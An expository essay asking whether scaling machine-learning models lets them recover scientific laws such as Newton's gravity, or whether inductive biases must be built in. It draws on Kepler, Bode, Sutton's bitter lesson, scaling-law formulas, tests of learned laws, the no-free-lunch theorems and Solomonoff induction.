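# Can Scaling Alone Recover the Laws of a Domain, or Must Structure Be Built In?

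## The question and the main positions

A scientific law is a short rule, over a few well-chosen variables, that holds across many situations. The standard example comes from astronomy. Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked through decades of observations by the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe and found that planets move on ellipses, that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that the square of a planet's year grows as the cube of its distance from the Sun. These rules let Kepler predict where a planet would be, but he could not explain why they held. Later in the century, Isaac Newton proposed that any two masses attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. All three of Kepler's rules follow from this law.

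The mathematical step from Kepler's rules to Newton's law of gravitation is short. A planet on a circular orbit of radius r and period T accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²r/T². Since T² ∝ r³ by Kepler's third rule, the acceleration is proportional to 1/r². Newton also claimed that the same force acts between all masses, which let him apply the rule to the Moon, comets and falling stones, none of which Kepler's planetary data covered.

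A rule can fit the data without being a law. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Terence Tao* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao compared Kepler with a later astronomer, Johann Bode. Bode's formula put the planets at roughly 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Uranus, discovered afterwards, fitted the formula, and so did Ceres, which was found in a gap where the formula predicted a planet. Then astronomers found Neptune at about 30 times the Earth's distance, where the formula gives about 39. Tao calls the fit a numerical fluke. Kepler's third law rested on similarly few data points, and Tao thinks Kepler was lucky that they led to the right conclusion.

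A machine-learning model that predicts a system well may have learned an accurate description of the cases it has seen, a general law, or a pattern that will fail on a case it has not yet encountered. Researchers disagree about which of these comes from scaling, which means improving a model by adding data, parameters and compute without changing its general design. Some expect a model to learn the law with enough scale. Others think the designer has to supply part of the structure.

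### How a model learns, and what scaling does

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A straight line y = wx + c has two, and a large language model has billions or more. The training data are examples of what the model should predict, and the loss measures how wrong its predictions are. For a model that predicts the next word, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11.

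Gradient descent trains a model by repeating one step many times. The computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L, where θ is all the parameters, ∇L is the slope of the loss and η sets the size of the step. A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers also measure its loss on held-back data, called the test loss.

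Most language models are transformers, general-purpose networks that predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. The items can be words or the successive positions of a planet. Developers often train a large model once on broad data, which makes it a foundation model, and then adapt it. The most common way to adapt it is fine-tuning, which continues training the model on a smaller dataset for a new task.

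As developers add parameters and data, test loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, and this regularity goes by the name of a neural scaling law. It is a law about training, and has no necessary connection with the laws of whatever the data describe. The most widely used form comes from work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 on a language model called Chinchilla, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) sets it out among its rivals:

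L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−a) + B·D^(−b)

N is the number of parameters and D the amount of data. L∞ is the loss that remains however large N and D become, for instance because the next word in a text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit L∞, A, B, a and b to the results of many training runs.

The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls with scale. Suppose b is 0.3, the model is so large that the middle term is negligible, the floor is 2.0 and the data term currently adds 0.4. Ten times the data multiplies the data term by 10^(−0.3), or almost exactly one half. The loss falls from 2.4 to 2.2, then to 2.1 with a hundred times the data and 2.05 with a thousand times. If b were 0.1, halving the data term would take about a thousand times the data.

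The formula also helps developers divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Training compute grows roughly as 6ND, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), so a bigger model means training on less data. The best split is where a·A·N^(−a) equals b·B·D^(−b), because there a one per cent increase in either model size or data reduces loss by the same amount.

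It is doubtful that such a curve reveals much about the domain. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe a leading hypothesis that the curves reflect statistical structure in natural data. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power-law curves in models trained on random walks over graphs, where neither the walks nor the graphs contain a power law. Lavie and colleagues also warn that the exponents depend on how researchers prepare the data, and that the form of the equation may be an artefact of the fitting. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version in which the effects of model size and data interact instead of simply adding. More importantly for the question of laws, test loss usually measures performance on new examples from the same range of situations as the training data. Bode's formula would have had an excellent test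 loss until 1846, when astronomers found Neptune much closer to the Sun than the formula predicted.

Bode could not have seen the problem from the data alone, because many curves pass through six points. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes a definition along these lines that the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave in 1980. A bias can arise without anyone intending it. In an example from Lavie and colleagues, gradient descent on a standard set of polynomials fits the simpler terms first and uses the more complicated ones for what remains.

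Built-in structure is an inductive bias that a designer deliberately adds through the architecture, the loss, the data or the language used for formulas in a search program. A designer might build a network so that rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces the same way, or add a penalty to the loss whenever predictions fail to conserve energy. Since every model has some bias, the dispute is about how specific to the domain that bias needs to be.

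### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building in domain-specific structure is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward by trial and error, saw one pattern repeat over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build in what they know about a domain, and performance improves at once. Progress then stalls, and a general method that can use more computation overtakes their method. He attributed this to the cost of computation, which falls exponentially, while expert knowledge grows far more slowly.

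His examples are chess, where deep search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997; Go, where search and self-play succeeded two decades later; speech recognition, where statistical models beat systems built on phonemes and the vocal tract; and computer vision. He also wrote that designers should stop looking for simple ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", because these are part of an endlessly complex outside world. They should build in only search and learning, the methods that can find such things.

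The cases in Sutton's essay are less clear-cut than he presents them. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in undated notes on the essay, says that Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess, scored positions with roughly 8,000 features, many of them taken from expert knowledge. One feature, which adjusted the value of a rook behind a pawn that could capture another pawn, mattered in the second game of the match. Nielsen grants that DeepMind's later AlphaZero, which started from only the rules, supports Sutton. But he objects that winning "ultimately" gives no timescale, and he guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that large-scale learning moves human ingenuity elsewhere, such as into hardware design, rather than removing it. Sutton himself says that the winning vision networks keep convolution (the same small filter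 applied across the whole image) and certain invariances, so some structure is still built in.

All of this evidence concerns performance. Winning at chess does not by itself show that a program has found a law of chess, and Sutton wrote only that general methods can find "good approximations". The stronger claim that scale finds laws needs a further premise, that at some point the most efficient way to predict everything is to represent the rule that generates it. Patel put a version of this premise to Sutton in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He suggested that a model could hardly imitate trillions of words of internet text without building a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules behind the data.

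Sutton rejected it, replying that language models predict what a person would say, while a world model would predict what will happen. When Patel raised the models' gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that working out the consequences of given mathematical assumptions differs from learning how the empirical world behaves. He called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson at all, since they use enormous computation but also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge. Part of this objection does not apply to a model trained on planetary positions, which are records of the world itself. Another part applies to any network. "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," he told Patel. He argued that if several solutions fit the data, nothing in the algorithm selects the one that generalises, and that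 models generalise only because researchers adjust them until they do.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, took these remarks to mean that Sutton, whom advocates of scaling revere, had changed sides. That overstates the change. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton still wants algorithms that scale with computation. He describes language models as both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they gained hugely from scale and will run short of human text. He also says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", though in practice they have been enemies. In July 2026 he started a company, Oak Lab, and called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. In a talk that month, covered by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*,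 he said that three-dimensional space and the laws of physics are features of this particular world that an agent should discover for itself. So Sutton opposes building laws in, but he also doubts that today's models will find them at any size.

### The case for building structure in

People who want physics built into the architecture start from the fact that physical theories hold far beyond the cases they were derived from. Newton worked out his law of gravitation on a few bodies in the solar system, and it holds for bodies nobody had seen at the time. Learned models generalize much less well. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) studied a transformer trained on orbits, which predicted positions well but gave nonsensical force laws that changed from sample to sample. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five architectures on eight kinds of physical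 dynamics under 25 test conditions. Larger models, pretraining and more complex data helped in some conditions, but did not make the models consistently accurate out of distribution (outside the range of situations in the training data).

Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist whom Nielsen quotes, says that some problems in lattice field theory (the simulation of quantum fields on a grid) are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once the network enforces the right symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies mainly where domain knowledge is weak or hard to write as mathematics. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar argument that has taken hold among chemists under the name "Bittersweet Lesson". On this argument, symmetries and conservation laws are truths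 about the world, not rules of thumb. This contradicts Sutton, who lists symmetries among the arbitrary contents that a designer should leave out.

Cranmer suspects that learning without the symmetry takes "much (exponentially?) more data and compute", and the crux is how much more. Suppose that b is 0.3 in the scaling formula and the other terms are negligible. If built-in structure halves the constant B, a general model needs about ten times the data to catch up, at every level of accuracy, and falling computing costs will eventually make that affordable. If the structure doubles the exponent to 0.6, the general model needs the square of the data: a million examples to match a thousand, a trillion to match a million. Sutton's argument from falling costs applies easily only in the first case. Which case holds for symmetric models of molecules is an empirical question.

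Building structure in does not guarantee that a network will recover the law either. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) compares an ordinary network with one whose loss includes a penalty for breaking a physical equation. The penalised network does better beyond its training range, but it too fails to generalise properly, because the penalty discourages violations without ruling them out.

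### Weak biases and a great deal of scale

A middle position holds that a model needs some structure, but only weak, general structure, and that scale can supply the rest. Beren Millidge's blog post *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) argues that most advances in AI came from inventing structures that could make use of more computation. A plain 1990s-style network could not classify the ImageNet photographs with any amount of compute, and older recurrent networks did far worse than transformers on language even with much more compute and data. The structure that helped with language was hardly specific to it, since the transformer's mechanism for weighing earlier items in a sequence also works for music or protein sequences.

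*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) looks for the most general bias. Classical universal induction considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can express. Such a learner would favour a short law, such as Newton's, over a long table of special cases, if the domain has one. This is an ideal, and whether gradient descent on a large transformer comes close to it is an empirical question. Lavie and colleagues report only a hypothesis that training tends towards simpler solutions among those that fit, and what is simple for a network may differ greatly from what is short for a physicist.

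This view is close to Sutton's own. He accepts elaborate algorithms as long as they scale, and he did not object to convolution. The view is harder to reconcile with Cranmer's examples, where a general bias apparently left the network with too much to learn.

### Why the answer matters

If a model has learned a law, people have some reason to rely on it in cases outside its training data, such as a new molecule or a storm stronger than any on record. If it has learned heuristics, rules of thumb that work on part of the data, its accuracy on familiar cases gives little warning of where it will fail. Developers who know that scaling will lead a model from heuristics to laws can spend their money on more scale. If they know it will not, they would do better to spend the money on building in structure, or to restrict the model to the situations it was trained on.

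One objection to building in structure is that too much of it may rule out new discoveries. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) points out that a method that enforces a symmetry perfectly cannot discover physics that violates it. A model with little built in avoids this problem, but it may predict well and still leave scientists with billions of parameters that nobody can interpret. The astrophysicist Miles Cranmer addresses this by fitting short equations to trained networks.

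The theory with the lower error can also be further from the truth. Tao recalls that Copernicus's Sun-centred system, with its circular orbits, was simpler than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one but less accurate, because astronomers had spent more than a thousand years adding corrections to Ptolemy's. Anyone choosing by fit to the observations would have preferred Ptolemy's system until Kepler replaced Copernicus's circles with ellipses.

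## What counts as having recovered a law

Bode's formula closely fitted every planet known before 1846, so a low error on known observations cannot by itself show that a model has found the law. Someone who claims that a network "has learned gravity" could mean any of five things, and each needs its own test. For a model trained on planetary orbits, the tests would be:

| Achievement | Test |
|---|---|
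| Accurate prediction in distribution | Hold back some orbits from the same range as the training data and measure the error on them. |
| Accurate prediction out of distribution | Choose in advance a range that the training data exclude, such as much longer periods, and measure the error there. |
| Internal encoding of the law's variables | Freeze the model and train a linear probe, a simple readout of its internal activations, to recover a quantity such as the planet's distance from the star. |
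| Use of those variables on new tasks | Fine-tune the model on a few examples of a different question with the same underlying variables, such as the force on the planet, and see whether it generalises as the law would. |
| A written equation that a person can check | Give the equation to someone who does not have the model. That person should be able to compute predictions, check the units and derive consequences that nobody fitted. |

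Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) trained a network on some of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars to convert a date directly into a position in the sky. The network reproduced the recorded positions, interpolated between them and captured the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards. But it had only fitted two curves made of straight segments, one for longitude and one for latitude. Each curve continues as a straight line after its last bend, so the predicted loops would stop soon after the observations end.

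A model can also encode a variable that it never uses. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* points out that a probe may read several sets of variables from the same activations, and that its success does not show which set drives the predictions. Freeborn similarly holds that a probe run only by the investigator is evidence about what the model contains but does not add to what the model can do.

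Using the right variables does not produce an equation either. A physicist who catches a ball has predicted its flight without solving any equations, and Freeborn counts this as real but tacit understanding. That understanding has limits, since the same physicist would probably miss the ball on the Moon. The advantage of a written equation is that other people can inspect, criticise and build on it, though it can still be wrong, as Bode's was.

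Finally, a model can predict well far beyond its training data without containing any of the variables physicists use to write the law. A single planet orbiting a single star is the clearest example, because one can predict its path perfectly without the idea of force.

### Two ways to predict an orbit

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, contrast two kinds of predictor, and they trained transformers that settled on each. The Keplerian predictor looks at all the planet's past positions and fits an ellipse with the star at one focus:

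r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos(θ − ω))

Here r is the planet's distance from the star, θ is its direction, and ω is the direction of closest approach. The ellipse has a long axis of length 2a, and its eccentricity e is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 as the ellipse gets longer and thinner. The predictor also needs the period T, but it uses neither mass nor force. It moves the planet along the ellipse so that the line from the star to the planet sweeps out an area of πab·Δt/T in every interval Δt, where b = a√(1 − e²) is half the short axis.

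The Newtonian predictor needs only the last two positions. Their difference gives the velocity. Gravity changes that velocity by an acceleration of GM/r² towards the star, where M is the star's mass and G is the gravitational constant, and the new velocity carries the planet to its next position. If x is the position measured from the star, the whole procedure is one line:

x(next) = 2x(now) − x(previous) − (GM/r³)·x(now)·Δt²

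The shorter the time step, the more accurate the result.

Kepler's third law follows quickly for a circular orbit. Gravity has to supply the acceleration that keeps the planet on its circle, so GM/r² equals 4π²r/T², and

T² = (4π²/GM)·r³

Kepler found that T² is proportional to r³, but for him the constant was just a number. In 1621 he noted that Jupiter's four bright moons obey the same proportion with a different constant. In Newton's version, the constant depends on the mass of the central body, which explains the difference and lets astronomers calculate Jupiter's mass from the orbits of its moons.

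The two predictors also agree on ellipses of every shape. Gravity always pulls the planet toward the star, so it cannot change the planet's angular momentum per unit of mass, h = r²·dθ/dt. The line from the star to the planet therefore sweeps out area at the constant rate h/2, which is Kepler's second law.

To get the ellipse, consider how much the velocity changes while the planet turns through a small angle dθ. The acceleration is GM/r² and the turn takes a time r²dθ/h. When one multiplies them, r² cancels. The velocity changes by (GM/h)·dθ towards the star, however far away the planet is. Adding up these changes gives a sideways velocity of (GM/h)(1 + e cos(θ − ω)), where e and ω are constants that depend on how the planet started. The sideways velocity is also h/r, so

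r = (h²/GM) / (1 + e cos(θ − ω))

This is the Keplerian predictor's ellipse, with a(1 − e²) = h²/GM. The orbit sweeps out area at a rate of h/2, so dividing the ellipse's area, πab, by h/2 gives the period T. It follows that T² = 4π²a³/GM for any ellipse.

Each description therefore translates into the other. In the plane of the orbit, the Keplerian predictor uses five numbers: a, e, ω, T and the time of closest approach. The Newtonian predictor also uses five: two coordinates of position, two of velocity, and GM. Philosophers call two theories with the same observable consequences observationally equivalent. No amount of data from this set of cases can favour one predictor over the other.

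When the data are noisy, the Keplerian predictor can even forecast better. Liu and colleagues found lower errors in their Keplerian transformers, which they attribute to a fit to the whole path being more robust. The equivalence also matters for interpreting the results in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Its simulated solar systems left out the planets' pull on one another, so Kepler's rules alone could account for every orbit in the training data.

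### Where the two predictors part

Suppose a planet circles its star once a year at a distance of 1 unit, and the star suddenly throws off a tenth of its mass, well clear of the planet's orbit. The planet's speed doesn't change at that instant, so its kinetic energy per unit of mass is still GM/2, where M is the star's old mass. Its potential energy per unit of mass is now −0.9GM, which brings the total to −0.4GM. For any elliptical orbit, this total equals −G times the star's mass, divided by 2a, where a is half the ellipse's long axis. Therefore 0.9/(2a) = 0.4, and a is 1.125 units. The planet now moves out as far as 1.25 units and takes about 1.26 years to complete an orbit.

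After the star loses mass, the Keplerian predictor keeps predicting the old circular orbit. It can fit a new ellipse once it has enough new positions, but nothing in it connects that ellipse to the old orbit. In the Newtonian predictor, only one number changes, and three successive positions are enough to calculate its new value. If the star had lost more than half its mass, the planet would have escaped.

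Newton's law accounts for a third body by adding a second pull of the same form. The orbit is then no longer a perfect ellipse, and the Keplerian predictor has no term for the cause. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune on the night he received Le Verrier's letter, within one degree of the predicted position. The discovery of Neptune, which contradicted Bode's formula, was strong evidence for Newton's law.

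An unbound flyby is the mildest of the three failures. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, an object moving faster than about 42 kilometres a second passes once and never returns. The Newtonian predictor needs no change, since the equation for r above still holds with e greater than 1 and gives an open curve called a hyperbola. The Keplerian predictor has no ellipse to fit and no period to measure. Allowing open curves and replacing the period with the rate at which the orbit sweeps out area could repair it. I see no comparable repair for the changing star or the third body without introducing something very like a force.

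To find out which solution a network has learned, an experimenter therefore has to test it where the solutions make different predictions, and more closed orbits would not help.

### Newton's law is approximate too

Newton's law corrects Kepler's third law even inside the solar system. A planet and its star pull on each other, so the M in the formula should be the sum of their masses. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass and, as expected, modern values of a³/T² are about one part in a thousand higher for Jupiter than for the Earth.

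Newton's own law fails at Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun creeps round by about 574 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for 532 of them. Le Verrier identified the discrepancy in 1859 and tried the idea that had worked for Uranus. He proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades and did not find it. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity supplied the missing part, which for each orbit is

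6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where c is the speed of light. For Mercury this comes to about a tenth of an arcsecond. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds.

Uranus and Mercury were both observed slightly off their predicted paths. Newton's law of gravity was right for Uranus, but the calculations left out Neptune, which had not yet been discovered. For Mercury, the law itself was wrong. Astronomers could not have known which explanation applied from the size of the error.

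Newton's law works well where speeds are far below that of light and GM/rc² is tiny. At Mercury that ratio is about 25 billionths. In the binary pulsar PSR 1913+16, a pair of very dense stars in a close orbit, the point of closest approach moves by 4.2 degrees a year, about 35,000 times faster than the relativistic part of Mercury's shift. Physicists are still testing Einstein's theory. The European and Japanese spacecraft BepiColombo went into orbit round Mercury on 21 November 2026, according to ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge*, and should measure two of the numbers that describe possible departures from the theory.

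A law is therefore fundamental only relative to another law. The more fundamental law holds over a wider range and explains why the older one worked within its own. Freeborn extends the sequence one step past Newton to Carl Friedrich Gauss, to explain why gravity follows an inverse square. An influence that spreads evenly from a point in three-dimensional space weakens in proportion to 1/r² because the surface area of a sphere grows in proportion to r². A network that had recovered only GM/r² would have recovered a law in this sense, even though Mercury's orbit deviates from it. A claim that a model has found "the" law of a domain is incomplete unless it states the range over which the law holds.

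### What is wrong with epicycles

Ancient astronomers put each planet on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre travelled round a larger one. Enough circles can reproduce any repeating path, including Kepler's ellipse, much as enough pure tones can add up to any repeating sound. An elliptical orbit with semi-major axis a and eccentricity e is approximately a circle with its centre 3ae/2 from the Sun, plus an epicycle of radius ae/2 that turns twice as fast. For Mars, whose eccentricity is 0.093, each further pair of circles cuts the remaining error roughly tenfold.

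One problem with epicycles is that they are so flexible they would have fitted a square orbit just as well. Their good fit is therefore poor evidence that planets really move on circles.

Ptolemy's circles also fail to support one another. The circles for Mars don't help an astronomer with Jupiter, the Moon or a cannonball. Freeborn uses the philosopher Ioannis Votsis's term "monstrous" for theories like this, in which evidence for one part doesn't support the rest. Ptolemy's system also gave each of the five planets a circle that moved in step with the Sun, without explaining why. If the Earth orbits the Sun, its yearly motion explains all five coincidences.

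Information theory offers a way to make the complaint exact. Let L(D) be the length of the data written out in full, L(H) the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. The hypothesis has found a pattern only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Kepler's third law passes this test easily. In the figures he used for six planets, a³/T² stays between 7.43 and 7.64 in the same units, while the periods differ by a factor of more than 120. The law reduces the numbers needed for each planet from two, a distance and a period, to one, and the saving grows with every planet, moon or asteroid added. Bode's formula uses three constants to fit six distances and needs a special exception for Mercury, so it saves very little and its fit could easily be luck.

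Compression is not quite enough, as Freeborn notes, because a model can compress its training data by using an accidental pattern in it. An image classifier, for example, may rely on the background of the photographs. The compression must still work when irrelevant features change. For an orbit, one could rotate the whole system or start the clock on another date, and check that the predictions rotate or shift in time by the same amount and are otherwise unchanged.

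A network with billions of parameters can compute a very simple function, so its size alone doesn't make it a set of epicycles. The relevant measure is the length of the shortest description of what it computes. If that length keeps growing with the training set, the network is behaving more like a table of cases. A table can still be reliable in a narrow domain, which may be enough for someone who needs forecasts only there.

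### Domains that may have no short law

All of this assumes that there is a short law to find. Sutton doubts that there is one for the contents of minds, among which he includes space and objects, and calls these contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex". In the Sequoia Capital interview, he and his former student Khurram Javed extend this idea into the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need continual updating. If they are right, it is a mistake to ask whether a model has recovered the law of such a domain, because a sprawling model accurately reflects the domain's complexity.

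Sutton's description seems wrong, or at least incomplete, for orbits. Newton's law fits on one line, yet three bodies that obey it can move in ways that no simple formula describes, so complicated behaviour doesn't prove that the rule behind it is complicated. The choice of variables also matters. Seen from the Earth, Mars speeds up, stops and doubles back, and a table of its sky positions seems to follow no simple rule until someone works out where Mars and the Earth are relative to the Sun.

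Still, some things have no short law. In a table of six planets, the periods can be calculated from the distances, but the distances must be listed because they appear to be accidents of how the solar system formed. Kepler spent years trying to derive them from the five regular solids, nested inside one another, and Bode's formula was another attempt to find a law for them.

The most useful evidence for or against a law comes from adding cases. If a short rule keeps working in new situations without new constants or exceptions, the domain has a law at least that wide. If every new region of the data needs its own constants, and what researchers learn in one region never improves predictions in another, the case for a law gets weaker. Success is stronger evidence than failure, because one successful equation shows that a short description exists, while a failed search may only mean that the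 searchers had the wrong variables. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can find the length of the shortest description of arbitrary data, so nobody can prove in general that a shorter one doesn't exist. A long record of failure could therefore support Sutton's claim about minds well, but could not establish it as conclusively as Newton's law refutes the same claim about planets.

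## Why learning needs a bias, and where the bias can enter

A learner cannot choose between Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force law from observations of closed orbits alone. In any domain, many rules fit a finite set of observations but disagree about unobserved cases, so a learner needs an inductive bias to recover a law.

The no-free-lunch theorems, best known from David Wolpert's work in the 1990s, make this argument precise. A small example shows most of the proof.

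### Eight cases and six observations

A rule that maps three bits to one bit has eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. Suppose a learner sees six of the inputs: 011 and 101 give 1, while 000, 001, 010 and 100 give 0. Four rules fit these examples, differing only in their outputs for the unseen inputs, 110 and 111. The last two columns show how many of the unseen cases each of two learners gets right.

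| Rule: output 1 if… | 110 | 111 | Learner A guesses 1, 1 | Learner B guesses 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least two bits are 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| exactly two bits are 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the third bit is 1 and so is at least one other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| the third bit is 1 and the first two differ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | | 1 | 1 |

Any other pair of guesses gives the same average, because half of the four rules output 1 on each unseen input and half output 0. The six observations could have come out in 64 ways, and each leaves four rules that split the same way. Averaged over all 256 rules, every learner is therefore right on exactly 50% of the unseen cases, whether it is a large transformer or random guessing. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* shows that, with n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m observations, k^(n−m) rules remain, and they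 split evenly over the possible answers to any unseen case. A seventh observation would leave two rules, which still give different outputs for the eighth input.

A learner cannot get its bias from earlier problems alone. The same paper shows that the counting argument applies again one level up, with each earlier problem as an observation and the next problem as the unseen case. It illustrates this with an evolving population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule for turning one number into another, in which every possible rule is equally common. Each day brings one test, and the creatures that answer wrongly die. After three days the survivors have all answered three tests correctly, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance. Selection produces creatures that generalise only if some rules were already more common than others in the first generation.

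### A preference for short descriptions

The 50% average gives all 256 rules equal weight, but there is no reason to think they are equally likely in the real world. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this their main objection to using the theorem as an argument for specialised learners. If data were random strings of bits, at most about one string in 500,000 could be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real data compress far better than random strings. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks to label images and rows of tables, then used the networks' predictions to encode the correct labels. For most datasets, the total number of bits, including those needed to store the network and the decoding program, was well below the number needed to list the labels.

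*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) reports a suggestion by Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick that networks generalise because the systems people want to predict usually have simple polynomial Hamiltonians. A Hamiltonian is the function, normally the total energy, that determines how a physical system changes.

If the world does favour simple rules, universal induction's general preference for short programs may be bias enough. Ray Solomonoff gave that preference an exact form in 1964. Take a computer that can run any program and feed it coin flips as its program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs come up far more often than long ones. The probability of a sequence x is then the sum over all the programs p whose output begins with x:

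M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The learner's probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the sequence x with a 1 added.

Suppose the data are 100 bits that alternate between 0 and 1. A program that alternates forever might take 30 bits. One that alternates 100 times and then prints only zeros has to store the number 100, so it might take 45. A program that lists the data might take 120. All three fit the data, but the first has 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times the weight of the second, so the learner predicts that the alternation will continue.

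The weights also limit how much the learner can lose by not knowing the law in advance. Measured in bits, its total loss on any sequence exceeds that of any rival predictor by at most the length of the rival's program. If a 1,000-bit program can express the law of a domain, not knowing the law adds at most 1,000 bits to the learner's total loss, however long the sequence is. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that a general learner with enough data needs no domain knowledge.

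No computer can run Solomonoff's learner, because some programs never finish and no general method can identify them all. Every computable substitute fails to learn some sequence that a program can generate. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument for this. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of 50% or less. A program only slightly longer than the predictor generates this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. Neural networks are computable, so this applies to them too.

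### Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

Goldblum and colleagues tested language models on number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 for i from 0 to 3. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that generates it, and found that the probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave the simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller versions did.

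GPT-3 might have learned this preference from its training text. But Goldblum and colleagues found that copies of GPT-2 with random parameters, which had seen no data, also produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would predict. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of a random network computing a given function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. They also found that this preference weakens, and the network generalises worse, when the network is set up in what physicists call a chaotic regime.

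Training may add to the preference. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) connects small weights to short programs for transformers that apply the same layer in a loop and store their weights at limited precision. It proves that the smallest total weight with which such a network can compute a function grows in proportion to K/log K, where K is the length of the shortest program for that function. The theorem describes the best network that exists, but doesn't show that gradient descent will find it. It also doesn't cover transformers with a fixed number of layers.

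In all these cases the preference is soft. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, networks learned to reproduce random labels on images almost perfectly, so nothing in their design prevents them from memorising the training examples. The same networks generalised well when trained on real labels.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, think this literature claims too much. Statisticians can prove that if a learner chooses from a sufficiently limited class of rules, its error on new data will be close to its error on the training data. The new explanations are about the simplicity of the one rule the network ends up with, and the three philosophers know of no theorem that connects this to generalisation. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity preference of standard networks suits images but works poorly for data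 in tables. Goldblum and colleagues had fed tables into image networks, one column per pixel, and the networks generalised well. The two findings are compatible because a general bias can be good enough to learn something in a domain and still be much worse than one that suits it.

### Simple in which language, and for which objective?

The line y = x passes through the points (4, 4), (8, 8) and (11, 11). So does the curve y = x³ − 23x² + 165x − 352. At x = 0 the line predicts 0 and the curve predicts −352. Most people would choose the line because it is simpler, but as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes, an equation that is simple in one coordinate system may be complicated in another. If someone had always recorded z = y − x³ + 23x² instead of y, the curve would be the straight line z = 165x − 352 and the line would be a cubic. The families y = ax + b and z = ax + b both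 have two adjustable constants, so we can't choose between them by counting constants.

Solomonoff's learner has the same weakness, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a standard defence, that the choice of language matters only for short sequences. Any universal language can imitate any other by using a translation program of fixed length, and enough data outweigh that added length. But scientists always have finite data, and Sterkenburg points out that for any particular dataset, one can choose a language that gives it almost any complexity.

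*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) shows that this defence conflicts with another, which is that computers can approximate Solomonoff's predictions even though they can't compute them exactly. No computable approximation has the long-run behaviour that makes the choice of language harmless.

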